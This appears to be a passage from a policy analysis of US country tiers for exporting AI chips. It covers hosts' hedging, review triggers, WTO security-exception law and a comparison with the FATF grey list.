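Denmark was one of the 18 top-tier countries in January 2025. That month Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out military or economic force to gain control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Kingdom of Denmark. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in its annual assessment that the United States was using threats of high tariffs to get its way and no longer ruled out force even against allies.

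On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, all of which had sent troops to Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10%, rise to 25% in June and last until the United States could buy the island. Four days later he ruled out force, announced the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general and withdrew the threat. All eight countries had been in the top tier, so a single dispute had strained US relations with almost half the tier.

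Denmark would have fallen in a ranking based on alignment because the United States had moved away from it, even though Danish customs enforcement had not changed. The United States did not restrict chip exports to Denmark over Greenland.

The United States had already shown in Ukraine how quickly it could withdraw support. On 28 February 2025 Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of reporters at the White House. Within a week Washington had paused military aid and stopped sharing intelligence, and an American company had cut off Ukrainian users' access to satellite images the US government had paid for. Intelligence sharing resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

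Ukraine was not a treaty ally, and the pause in intelligence sharing lasted only about a week. The episode is still relevant to hosts because intelligence, like computing power rented from an American cloud company, is a service that the supplier can stop without entering the country. Chips that a host owns would keep working after a dispute, at least until they needed spare parts, new software or replacement. A government worried about a sudden cut-off therefore has a reason to buy chips rather than rent them, while the supplier has a reason to rent them out rather than sell them.

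### How hosts respond

A host hedges when it keeps enough alternatives that no single supplier can seriously harm it by leaving. The European Union has tried to do this by building more of its own computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Steptoe thought deal-making in Washington might lead the EU to speed up such plans, either to manage alone or to make itself indispensable to the United States.

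The first of these aims is far off. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany in 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. European ownership protects users if an American cloud company cuts off its service, but not if BIS refuses a licence for the next generation of chips. The EU is closer to being indispensable, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Using that position in a dispute would hurt Europe too, since ASML depends on American parts and customers.

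Muzikarova warned that central and eastern Europe could drift towards China, and noted that Hungary received 44% of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023. But that investment came two years before the tiers, so it cannot have been a response to them. She also conceded that most countries in the region could not yet have used their full quota of chips.

Purchases of Chinese AI chips outside China seem to have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had just warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US law. Supply was another obstacle. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. That was far below the projection CSIS had cited, and officials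 defending export controls have a reason to prefer low estimates. On either estimate, a host that wanted to replace tens of thousands of Nvidia chips would have struggled to find enough Chinese ones.

Gulf states hedge more in networks and software. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) described data centres and telecoms networks that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent had built in the region over nearly a decade. Much of this equipment was still running after some Gulf AI companies had turned to American partners. Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download. A Gulf company can run one of these on American chips, so it would still have a model if an American developer withdrew its own, but it would still depend on the chips.

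Gulf governments have still moved closer to Washington on chips. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported in November that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening their cooperation with the United States. A government that keeps a Chinese telecoms network while signing American agreements may be hedging, or it may just find the network expensive to replace.

In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale (2026) wrote that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to work with both American and Chinese technology, and thought the November rule made this harder. Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore argued more broadly, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026), that Washington was increasingly willing to act alone on advanced chips, even at its partners' expense.

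Singapore's government chose to cooperate. On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong backed the offer to help with American checks (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised Singapore's cooperation. *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported his view that the country could help set a standard for trusted AI data centres. The licence requirement was then less than two weeks old and still in force.

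So far, hosts have complained more often than they have switched suppliers. This is weak evidence that they trust the United States, because American chips are better and Chinese ones are scarce. A host that doubts its supplier but has no alternative will cooperate now while investing in one. If that investment succeeds, the supplier will lose much of its leverage at about the time the current data centres need their second or third set of chips.

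### Review dates and triggers

Officials could keep fewer countries in outdated tiers by reviewing them on fixed dates. If 3% of 150 countries changed enough each year to belong in a different tier, 4.5 would be in the wrong tier after one year without a review, about 9 after two years and about 21 after five.

Frequent reviews can also introduce mistakes. The test described earlier catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases. If it is equally good at detecting changes, an annual review would catch 3.6 of the 4.5 countries whose proper tier had changed, but it would also flag about 15 whose tier was still right. If officials moved every flagged country, four in five moves would be wrong, and the list would be less accurate than if they had made no changes.

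Requiring a second, independent test would bring the totals to about 2.9 correct moves and 1.5 wrong ones. Officials should therefore keep a country in its tier by default and require more than one kind of evidence to move it. They could review most countries briefly every two years and fully assess only the doubtful ones.

A fixed review date can make planning harder, as G42's April 2027 deadline does. Projects are easier to finance when existing access continues after a review unless officials find a reason to change it than when access ends unless they renew it, but the supplier gives up some leverage by letting access continue by default.

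To deal with changes between reviews, the supplier could publish a list of events that would trigger an immediate assessment, such as the seizure of a foreign-owned data centre, a refusal to admit inspectors, withdrawal from a security agreement or the start of a war nearby. Knowing which events do not count would help hosts just as much. If the supplier excluded tariffs, court judgments and territorial claims, a country in Denmark's position, or in South Korea's during its dispute with Japan, could expect to keep its chips.

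If a fixed number of smuggling cases led to demotion, a government close to the limit would have a reason to stop looking for smugglers. A better trigger for demotion is a government's refusal to investigate credible evidence, because an honest host could then find any number of smugglers without being demoted.

Published triggers bind the supplier less when the law containing them is easy to change. A new administration can rewrite a regulation within months, as happened in 2025. The AUKUS exemption is harder to undo because Congress wrote the grounds for suspension into a statute. A similar law for chips would give hosts more confidence, but it could prevent officials from responding to a danger it did not list.

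### Existing sites and gradual demotion

A demotion could apply only to new projects. A data centre that opened under the old terms could then keep its chips, repair them and perhaps replace them once. This would protect investors who relied on the old tier. The 90-day grace period in the November 2026 rule offered much less protection.

If existing sites are protected, a host that suspects it may lose its place will order as many chips as it can while they still count as existing. Steptoe reported that Chinese companies did this before earlier controls took effect. BIS could protect only chips that were installed and running on the announcement date, but developers with half-finished buildings would then have no protection.

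Whether to protect existing sites should also depend on why the host was demoted. If its foreign policy has drifted, the supplier risks little by leaving old chips in place, because they lose value every year. If the host is leaking chips to a barred country, or seems about to seize the site, protecting the site would let the leak or the risk of seizure continue.

A supplier could demote a country gradually by first freezing its total computing power, then licensing only replacements, and finally stopping those too. A year between steps would give the host time to correct the problem and companies time to move their work, but it would also give smugglers time to stock up. That may be why BIS gave only three days' notice in November 2026. Slow steps seem right for political drift and weak laws, where the danger builds gradually. A proven diversion network calls for an immediate stop, preferably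 aimed at the companies involved.

### Limits on what goes abroad

The supplier can also rely less on forecasts by limiting how much it has to lose. The 2025 rule contained several such limits. Besides the national caps and the 7% and 25% limits on American cloud companies, BIS would have restricted approved companies from the middle tier to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Steptoe said the purpose was to keep middle-tier countries at least a year behind the most advanced capabilities.

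Unlike a ranking, a limit reduces how much a company can lose even if officials have misjudged the host. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing the chips it places in any one country over the life of the site. If it has 25% of its computing power abroad, it expects to lose 2.5% of its total, whether it uses one country or spreads the chips equally over four. But the chance of losing the whole 25% falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 if the four risks are independent. They would not be independent if all four countries were in the Gulf, where one war damaged data centres in two countries on the same morning in March 2026. A limit for each region would address this better than the 7% limit for each country.

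Model weights need a separate limit, because deleting them from a site does not retrieve a stolen copy. The supplier could let a host have many chips but keep the newest weights elsewhere for a year or so, until a stolen copy would be worth less.

Host governments dislike limits because they restrict honest countries as well as dishonest ones, and a low limit leaves the host with empty buildings. But if the supplier keeps to a limit, hosts can plan around it more easily than around a tier that may be revised. A developer who knows in 2027 how much computing power a country can have until 2042 can plan the power supply and the loan around that figure. The developer may prefer a modest fixed allowance to unlimited access that the next administration could withdraw.

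## Whether country tiers can be defended

Limits on what goes abroad make misjudging a country less dangerous, but a government in a low tier can still ask what justifies its place. A ranking can be defensible in three senses. It is reasoned if the supplier publishes its criteria and treats similar countries alike. It is lawful if it complies with the supplier's own law and the treaties it has signed. It is acceptable if the ranked countries have some reason to go along with it besides needing the chips.

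One way to test whether a ranking is reasoned is to give an official the criteria and the data, without the countries' names, and see whether the official produces the same list. The 2025 tiers would probably fail, because the two stated conditions do not explain why Taiwan was in the top tier and Poland was not. The November 2026 list comes with even less explanation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release about the rule did not mention the five countries. The criteria must also bear on the risks, since a supplier could consistently rank countries by something irrelevant, such as the length of their coastlines.

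### What American law requires

The statement of policy in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* requires a control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", a standard that would suit a published ranking of countries. It lets officials use controls only as far as necessary, and only after considering the effect on the American economy. It also says that controls work best when several countries apply them together.

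In the same sentence, Congress required both predictability and flexibility to deal with new threats, but it did not settle which should prevail. In January 2025, BIS cited predictability as a reason for giving exporters four months to comply, and it took public comments during that time. In November 2026, it gave them three days, and comments close two months after the rule took effect. Derek Johnson reported that BIS relied on the 2018 act to skip prior notice and comment.

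It could do so because a section of the act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most export-control work from the general law that makes agencies publish proposed rules for comment. The section also removes the usual right to ask a court whether an agency's decision was arbitrary. The law that Congress repealed in 2018 had the same exemptions, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows, but it also declared that the public should, where practicable, be able to comment before controls took effect. Congress did not carry that declaration into the new section.

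A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Entity List placement of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that BIS had likely violated a clear limit in the act.

Two duties to give reasons remain. The president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before changing the export regulations, and must explain the intent and rationale of the change. The act's licensing provisions also require officials to tell an applicant why they refused a licence. A Malaysian data-centre company would therefore learn something about why its application was refused, but Malaysia's government has no similar right to learn why BIS listed the country, because it is not an applicant.

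A president can therefore adopt almost any set of tiers, even a badly reasoned one, without much risk of losing in an American court.

### The security exception in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to rank each other in this way, unless an exception applies. Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to similar exports bound for every other member. Article XI bans most quotas and restrictive licences on exports. Capping chip exports to Poland but not to Germany appears to break both rules.

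The United States would rely on Article XXI(b), which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military, or be taken in wartime or some "other emergency in international relations". For decades members disagreed about who decides whether these conditions are met.

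A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the movement of Ukrainian goods by road and rail through Russia to Central Asia. Russia replied that only it could judge its own security. The panel disagreed and held that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'", as a blog post on the ruling, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), recorded. It took the question in steps:

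1. The panel decides for itself whether a war or emergency exists. It found that one had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014.
2. The member chooses its own essential security interests, but has to state them clearly enough and in good faith.
3. The restrictions have to be a plausible way of protecting those interests.

Russia passed every step and won the case.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that the world's excess steel capacity amounted to an emergency. *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, by Jon Johnson, explains that the panel gave the United States broad discretion over what was necessary but required that one of the listed circumstances actually exist. According to the Third World Network, an organisation that follows trade policy for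 developing countries, the panels found no such emergency and recommended that the United States change the tariffs.

Another ruling that month was closer to chip tiers. After China imposed the national security law on Hong Kong, the United States required goods from the territory to be labelled "China". A panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong, but found that relations had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency.

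The United States could defend tiers by pointing to its relations with China and arguing that restricting chips in Malaysia is a plausible way to keep them from the Chinese military. It might also invoke the clause on goods that supply a military. Either argument would be easier to make for Malaysia, where investigators have looked into suspected diversion, than for Portugal or Poland. A panel that followed the 2019 ruling would ask what interest each restriction protected, so a well-reasoned ranking would also be easier to defend as lawful. Limits on renting out computing power might fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has a very similar exception.

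A host country that won such a case would probably get nothing from it. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2022) rejected the metal rulings and denied that the WTO could review national security decisions. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments. The law firm Wiley noted in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

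In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to adopt an interpretation of the security exception. Under it, a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception, according to the blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Adopting an interpretation takes three-quarters of the 166 members, or 125 votes. That seems out of reach because most other members reject the American view. Every panel that had considered that view when the law firm Akin Gump wrote *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* had also rejected it.

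Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, objected that the proposal would protect industrial policy in a way that most developing countries could not use. Chips are a good example, because a country that makes no advanced chips gains nothing from being free to ration them.

### Acceptance and the European single market

Governments can comply with a ranking without accepting it. Garcia Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, described recent agreements in which partners with less bargaining power align their security policies with American priorities, and argued that the agreements are deliberately unequal and easy to leave. Host countries' compliance with chip rules looks similar. Singapore offered to help American inspectors within a day of its listing, but it had few other sources for the chips.

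Being listed also harms a country's reputation, which matters if it promotes itself as a safe place to do business. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) raised this risk, though they also saw a chance for the region to tighten oversight. A government has a reason to do so if it thinks the criteria are fair, but it may do only the minimum required if it thinks it was singled out.

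Ranking countries is most difficult within the European Union (EU). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* concluded that the 2025 tiers fractured the EU's internal market. Borders between members are open, EU treaties prohibit most restrictions on exports from one member to another, and EU rules let most dual-use goods move between members without a licence. German officials could not easily have stopped a shipment to Warsaw just because the United States had put Poland in a lower tier, so the United States would have had to rely on German companies to obey American law.

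The headquarters test denied Polish companies the top tier's terms even when they operated in Germany. This also conflicted with their right under EU law to set up in Germany under the same conditions as German companies.

If the danger is diversion, the free movement of goods is a strong argument for putting all 27 EU members in one tier. Smugglers can take chips out through whichever member has the weakest export checks, so stricter checks elsewhere do little to protect the supplier. The argument is much weaker if the danger is that the host's own agencies will seize or steal model weights, because a data centre stays in one country and one member's government may be much more likely than another's to interfere with it. A supplier could therefore treat the EU as a unit for chip sales and still judge each country before approving a site for the newest models.

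### The argument for tiers in five premises

The case for sorting countries into tiers rests on five claims.

1. The risks of hosting depend largely on the host state.
2. Officials can measure the relevant properties of a state in advance.
3. Countries fall into a few groups, so treating each group alike loses little.
4. The groups stay correct for long enough.
5. A rule for each group does better than case-by-case licensing or facility checks would at the same cost.

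**The host state.** Companies in the UAE have been able to control some of the risks themselves, which counts against the first claim. Defenders of tiers can reply that inspectors need the host state's permission to enter, and that no operator can prevent a seizure or a missile strike. This reply is sound, but it supports a different list from the ones BIS wrote. BIS based its 2025 top tier partly on the risk of diversion and its November 2026 list entirely on it, and a well-run company can do a lot to control that risk.

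One objection to country tiers is that a country's reliability is hard to measure. The Peddling Peril Index gave above-average scores to the countries through which restricted goods reached Russia, and no index is a good guide to whether a government will seize a data centre. But an official who handles licences one at a time has the same problem. To judge a shipment to Thailand, that official needs a view of Thai enforcement, and will probably form it with less care than a team that studies every country. This answers the objection for enforcement capacity. The licensing official is better placed to judge a government's intentions, because the decision comes later, when more is known about who is in power.

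**Coarse groups.** Putting countries into classes loses less information than one might expect. Suppose that a single quality is spread evenly across countries, and that the supplier divides the scale into k equal classes and treats every country as average for its class. Then

share of the variation lost = 1 / k²,

where variation means the statistical variance. Two classes lose 25% and three lose only 11%. The 2025 tiers would have done much worse because they were so unequal, with roughly 9%, 78% and 13% of countries. For unequal classes the loss is the sum of the cubes of these shares:

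0.09³ + 0.78³ + 0.13³ ≈ 0.48.

Almost half the variation would have disappeared, and nearly all of that reduction would have been within the middle tier. An extra tier in the middle, as CSIS proposed, would therefore have helped a good deal.

The calculation assumes that only one quality matters, but alignment and enforcement capacity both do, and their weights can decide which of two countries ranks higher. If the two qualities were unrelated and equally important, a single ranking could capture at most half of the variation in them, however many tiers it had. They are probably somewhat related, which would reduce the loss. The best response is to use separate lists for separate risks, such as one for chips and another for model weights. Exporters already consult several country lists, so this would not be a great burden.

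A top tier of 18 countries may not stay wholly correct for five years, but most of its placements probably will. Individual licences also become outdated, because officials may not revisit their judgement of the host until a four-year licence expires. The more serious objection is that data-centre buildings outlast any sensible review period. Defenders of tiers can answer this only if the supplier protects existing sites. They also have to explain why American policy towards the groups of countries changed much more between January 2025 and November 2026 than most of the countries themselves did.

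Tiers let officials spend more time on doubtful cases. Suppose exporters make 10,000 requests a year, 6,000 of them for top-tier countries. Smugglers are behind 30 of those 6,000 and 160 of the other 4,000. Officials have enough time to spend 40 hours on every request, or to approve top-tier requests without review and spend 100 hours on each of the rest. If a 40-hour review catches 60% of smugglers, reviewing everything catches 114 of the 190. The tiered system does better only if a 100-hour review catches more than 114 of the 160, or about 71%.

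Smugglers would also notice which requests nobody was reviewing. If they moved 30 attempts to the top tier, only 130 would remain in the tiers officials review. Even if officials caught 75% of those, they would stop about 98, fewer than the 114 they would catch by reviewing everything. But thousands of honest buyers in the top tier would get their chips without waiting. Whether tiers are worth it depends on how quickly smugglers shift to the top tier, which nobody has measured, and on how much the supplier values fast trade with its allies.

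Months of facility inspection make sense for a campus that will hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but not for a university that wants fifty. A supplier could use country tiers for small and medium orders and require facility checks for the largest sites in every tier. The 2025 rule partly did this by letting approved companies exceed national caps, although it required less of sites in the top tier.

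### Secrecy and reasons

Published criteria would help governments to improve and let outsiders check the supplier's decisions, but American officials have two main reasons to resist.

Explaining a country's tier can expose intelligence sources. If BIS told a government that one of its customs chiefs was taking bribes from smugglers, the government might work out who had informed on him. This risk is a reason to withhold evidence, but hardly a reason to withhold the criteria. A supplier can announce that it looks at prosecutions, company registers and access for inspectors without revealing a source.

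The second is the bargaining power that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy hoped to preserve with vague requirements. But vague requirements can discourage the reforms the supplier wants, because a government may not carry them out if it doubts that they will be enough.

Article XXI(a) of the GATT also lets a member withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* noted that no panel had defined how this right affects the review of a security claim. A member could in theory invoke the security exception and refuse to provide the facts needed to judge its claim.

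Sanctions on suspected terrorists suggest a compromise between secrecy and due process. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down an asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The next year the United Nations created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its sanctions list. The court later accepted that authorities could keep some evidence secret, as long as judges could examine it and the person received a summary where possible. A country that supplies chips could similarly publish its criteria, give each government a confidential summary of its weaknesses, and let officials outside BIS with security clearances review disputed placements. Governments have less claim to due process than individuals, but companies and workers in a restricted country bear much of the cost.

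### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has publicly ranked countries for more than two decades. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its blacklist is for countries, such as North Korea and Iran, that have not dealt with serious weaknesses. Its grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix theirs under supervision.

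Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well those laws work in practice, then publish a report. In the evaluations that began in 2014, a country qualified for closer review if, for example, assessors rated its effectiveness low on six or more of eleven goals. It normally had a year to improve. If it did not improve enough, it received an action plan and went on the grey list. To leave the list, it had to complete the plan and pass an inspection visit.

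| | FATF grey list | 2025 chip tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Published ratings and thresholds | Two general conditions |
| Evidence on each country | Published report | None published |
| Way to a better status | Action plan | Higher cap in return for assurances; no stated route to the top tier |
| Does the ranker face the same test? | Yes | No |

The last row matters for acceptability. FATF members evaluate each other, and Turkey and South Africa have both been on the grey list while they were members. FATF has also listed EU countries, including Malta in 2021 and Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023. Different ratings within a single market are therefore possible, and they are easier to manage because FATF asks banks to take a grey-listed country's risks into account but doesn't stop goods from crossing its borders.

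There is good evidence that being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leads countries to change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime, because banks moved money away from listed countries. By early 2024 FATF had publicly identified more than 100 jurisdictions, and over 80 had made enough reforms to leave the process. The UAE was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024.

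Listing is also expensive for the country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and statistical controls may not fully account for them. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a more modest effect in data on international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change.

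Better laws have not always produced better enforcement. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012. Yet it still rated 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. A chip supplier that published a similar checklist should expect countries to pass new export laws well before they bring new prosecutions.

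Published criteria have not kept politics out of country lists. Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete a second action plan after nearly finishing the first. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, credited his own government with keeping Pakistan there. Removal can also be disputed. Two months after FATF took the UAE off the grey list, the European Parliament blocked a proposal to remove it from the EU's list of high-risk countries.

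FATF's method suits enforcement capacity, because inspectors can check whether a country has investigators and a usable register of company owners. It would work less well for alignment or the risk of seizure. A government can hire more customs officers to complete an action plan, but no action plan could have ended the dispute over Greenland unless Denmark gave up the island.
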